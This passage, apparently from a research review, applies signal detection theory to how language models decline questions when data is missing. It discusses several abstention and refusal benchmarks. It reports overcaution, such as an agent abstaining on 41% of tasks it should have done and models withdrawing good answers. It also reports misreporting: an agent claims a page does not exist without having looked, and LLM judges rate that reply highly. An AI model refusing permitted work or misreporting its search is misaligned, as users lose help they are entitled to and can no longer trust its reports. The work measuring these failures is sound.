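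Giving models an option to decline can also reduce correct answers. *MuSeToM* (2026) asked models whether characters in short stories had changed their beliefs. Adding an "insufficient information" option cut wrong reports of a change from 41.7% to 35.0% in the hardest cases, but also cut correct reports from 76.7% to 59.2%.

### Why decline rates mislead

A model may decline more often because it recognises gaps better or because it declines all questions more readily. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, separates these two causes.

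The theory treats each table as giving the model a varying amount of evidence that information is missing. The model declines when that evidence passes a threshold. The statistic *d′* ("d prime") measures how well the model tells tables with gaps from complete ones. It is the distance between the average evidence for each group. The *criterion*, *c*, measures where the threshold sits, and a positive *c* means the model is reluctant to decline.

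If *H* is the share of tables with gaps that the model declines and *F* is the share of complete tables that it declines, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(90%) is 1.28 and *z*(5%) is −1.64.

A hypothetical model declines to answer on 90% of tables with visible gaps, 30% of tables with invisible gaps and 5% of complete tables. After the researchers add a "cannot tell" option, the model declines on 60% of tables with invisible gaps and 20% of complete tables.

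| | Gaps declined | Complete tables declined | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible gaps | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Invisible gaps | 30% | 5% | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Invisible gaps, with "cannot tell" | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |

The model now declines twice as many invisible gaps, but it is no better at telling them from complete tables. A *d′* of 1.1 means that, given a complete table and one with an invisible gap, it would pick out the one with the gap about 78% of the time. For visible gaps, it would be right 98% of the time.

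If 100 of every 1,000 tables had an invisible gap, the model with the new option would catch 30 more of them but wrongly decline 135 more complete tables. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If the model had instead become better at recognising gaps, it might decline 60% of invisible gaps and still only 5% of complete tables, which would give a *d′* of 1.90.

Even a high *d′* can mislead if the comparison is too easy. Suppose the model also declined to answer for 85% of the tables with blanks when asked whether at least 30% of patients benefited, a question those tables settle despite the blanks. Its *d′* between open and settled questions about tables with blanks would be only 0.25, because it would be detecting blanks without working out whether they affect the answer.

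The measure is also imprecise in small studies. With 200 tables of each kind, the figure of 1.12 would be uncertain by about 0.35 in either direction, which is too much to detect modest changes. The value of *c* also depends on which gaps a test includes. In the example, *c* differs between visible and invisible gaps even though the model declines 5% of complete tables in both cases. For this reason, Dong and colleagues warn against comparing criteria across benchmarks.

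The theory also assumes that changing a model's willingness to give a response does not change *d′*. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this for models' judgements about texts. Attempts to shift willingness moved the criterion in all 14 usable comparisons but reliably changed *d′* in only three.

### What instructions change

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied this separation to harmful requests. They wrote eight families of *system prompt* (the standing instruction a developer places before a conversation), each at three levels of clarity, and tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit, and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

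The prompts affected the criterion more than *d′*. After accounting for the other factors, prompt family explained 28.6% of the remaining variation in the criterion and 8.0% of that in *d′*. All 13 models were more inclined to refuse under prompts that emphasised refusing than under prompts that emphasised answering. Clearer instructions lowered the average criterion from 0.51 to 0.36, but the rise in *d′* from 2.36 to 2.41 was not statistically significant.

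One family of prompts told models to answer only when the evidence supported it, much like the instructions in abstention tests. Its average *d′* was 2.25, lower than the 2.46 for prompts that told models to answer directly.

The study has some weak points. It tested each of the three closed models on at most 30 requests. A small Llama model labelled the replies, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 69% of a sample.

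Refusing harmful requests is also a different task from spotting missing data, but a medical study found a similar pattern with missing information. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) added one unanswerable example to a prompt, and 12 of 13 models declined more often. Together the models withdrew 272 answers to answerable questions and gave 55 fewer answers to unanswerable ones. About three quarters of the withdrawn answers had been reasonably good.

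Instructions can improve *d′* if they list what to check. *AgentAbstain* compared a sentence permitting agents to decline with a longer policy instructing them to look for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools. The longer policy raised *d′* from 1.49 to 1.90 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 1.32 to 1.80 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.7 it barely changed *d′*, but the agent abstained on 41% of the tasks it should have done, up from 19%. The policy was written with knowledge of the problems in the benchmark, so an ordinary developer's instructions would probably help less.

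### Eight models on Arctic science

The Arctic science test that Wilcox and colleagues call ArcticAbstain shows how much this separation matters with real models. Every model answered each of the 194 questions three times with the right answer among the options and three times without it.

The last column below is calculated from the published rates. Because *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%, the calculation adds 0.5 to each count of declines and 1 to each total, as in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study.

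| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer missing | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 0.19 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.8 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.0 |

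Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 have almost the same *d′*, although Fable abstained about five times as often. Even Astra's 0.31 is low. A model with that score, given both versions of a question, would pick the one with no right answer about 59% of the time.

The two highest *d′* scores, Sol's and Terra's, are the least reliable because a few different replies would change them substantially. When the right answer was missing, Sol abstained in only about 12 of 582 replies and Terra in about 9. When it was present, Sol abstained once and Terra never did. A good test should therefore include at least one format in which each model declines fairly often.

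Besides ignorance of Arctic science, faulty items may have lowered the scores, because only automated checks, and no Arctic experts, reviewed them.

### Did the agent look?

An agent that can search can also answer through a gap by reporting that something doesn't exist without looking in the right places. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tests for this using the records of a simulated company. For each question, the test lists the places where an answer could be, and a log shows which of them the agent opened. The search counts for 70% of the score and the answer for 30%.

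In one case, the agent had to say whether an employee named Jamie was involved in creating a page on the company's internal site on a certain day. It replied that no such page existed and cited other records. The page did exist, but the agent had never opened it. Two other language models, which saw only the question and the reply, rated the reply 0.9 and 0.85 out of 1, while Flynt's test gave it 0.19.

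Across 39 such questions, the agent's average answer score was 0.36 with search tools and 0.49 without access to the records. A shallow search that finds nothing may be worse than no search if the agent takes that as proof that nothing is there. But Flynt tested only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a small set of questions.

The clinic test could use the same method, with the mailing list of 1,000 patients in a separate file beside the short table. An agent that never opened the list would have missed its best chance to find the gap, but one that counted the names and still reported 80% would have answered despite having evidence of the gap.

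*AgentAbstain* made a similar distinction for problems that appear only partway through a task, such as a failed tool or conflicting records. In 74% of the failures, the agent had received evidence of the problem and carried on. In 23%, it never came across that evidence. Missing patients are harder to recognise than a failed tool, so the split could be quite different for them.

### What remains hard

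Every table leaves somebody out, so researchers have to agree on which omissions matter. *INCONVENIENT* (2026), a benchmark of unrepresentative samples, notes that a biased sample contains no sign of its own bias. The answer key therefore has to rely on outside information. The clinic question has a clear key when it includes the note "Forms sent: 1,000", but without that note two careful statisticians might disagree about whether "80%" was a fair reply.

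Trained checkers find mislabelled items. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) reviewed 250 claims paired with related but supposedly insufficient evidence. In 10.8% of cases, the evidence did settle the claim, or the item was ambiguous or invalid.

Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by asking questions with a calculable tipping point. Suppose they vary how many of the 1,000 patients reply, keep 80% of the replies positive, and ask whether at least half of all patients benefited. With 625 replies, 500 patients are known to have benefited, which is enough to answer yes, but 600 replies give only 480, so the answer depends on the missing patients. A model that does the calculation should switch from declining to answering at 625 replies, whereas one that reacts to how much is missing wouldn't necessarily switch there.

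Grading qualified answers is also difficult. *AgentAbstain* counts a request for clarification as abstaining, while Gupta and Tanwisuth count it as not refusing. When an effect isn't identifiable, Leban and colleagues give credit only for declining, so even a correct range of possible effects gets none. A fairer grader would record separately whether the reply gives a figure for all 1,000 patients, states the assumption behind it, and gives the range. Researchers could then calculate *d′* twice, counting qualified answers first as declines and then as answers, to see whether their conclusions change.

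The wording of a test question can also reveal whether it is answerable. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, trained a simple classifier to spot unanswerable questions from their words alone. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 on a popular benchmark, but only 0.59 on questions from a single internet forum.

The three versions of the clinic's table come with the same questions, so a model can't tell them apart by the wording. But if every complete table had 1,000 rows and every table with an invisible gap had 400, a model could learn to decline short tables. Some complete tables should therefore have 400 rows and the note "Forms sent: 400". Most tables should also be complete, because a long run of incomplete ones would suggest to the model that the test was about gaps.

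Finally, researchers should report results for each kind of gap separately. Qiu and colleagues trained a small model on claims whose evidence was either sufficient or an empty placeholder. It recognised every new placeholder and none of the cases where the evidence was related but insufficient. On a test with equal numbers of the two, the model would average 50%, which would hide its complete failure on the second kind.

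### Results that would count against each explanation

If question format and scoring cause models to answer through invisible gaps, the difference in performance between the two kinds of gap should shrink when a prompt offers a way to decline and penalises errors. A *d′* that stayed near 3 for visible gaps and near 1 for invisible ones in every format would count against this explanation. Past training could still account for the difference, but not if a model trained on both kinds of gap, with equally accurate labels and equal rewards, still did much worse on invisible ones.

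If models take the easiest acceptable response, they should decline more often when answering takes more work. This view would lose much of its support if scattering the 400 replies across 20 files didn't make models decline more often.

If models regularly mentioned the 600 missing patients in their reasoning and still reported 80% for everyone, that would be evidence against the view that they fail to make the necessary inference. A weaker version of this view is that models can make the inference but don't do so unprompted. The evidence would count against that version if a reminder to consider how the rows were collected left *d′* unchanged and only made models decline more tables of every kind.

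The view that answering is often the better response can't easily explain a large difference in how a model responds to the two incomplete tables. The tables contain the same information, so a model that sensibly weighed the downsides of answering and declining should treat them alike. Such a model should also respond to evidence about the missing patients. If the note added that dissatisfied patients rarely return forms, and the model still answered 80% without qualification just as often, it would be hard to argue that the answer rested on a sensible assumption.
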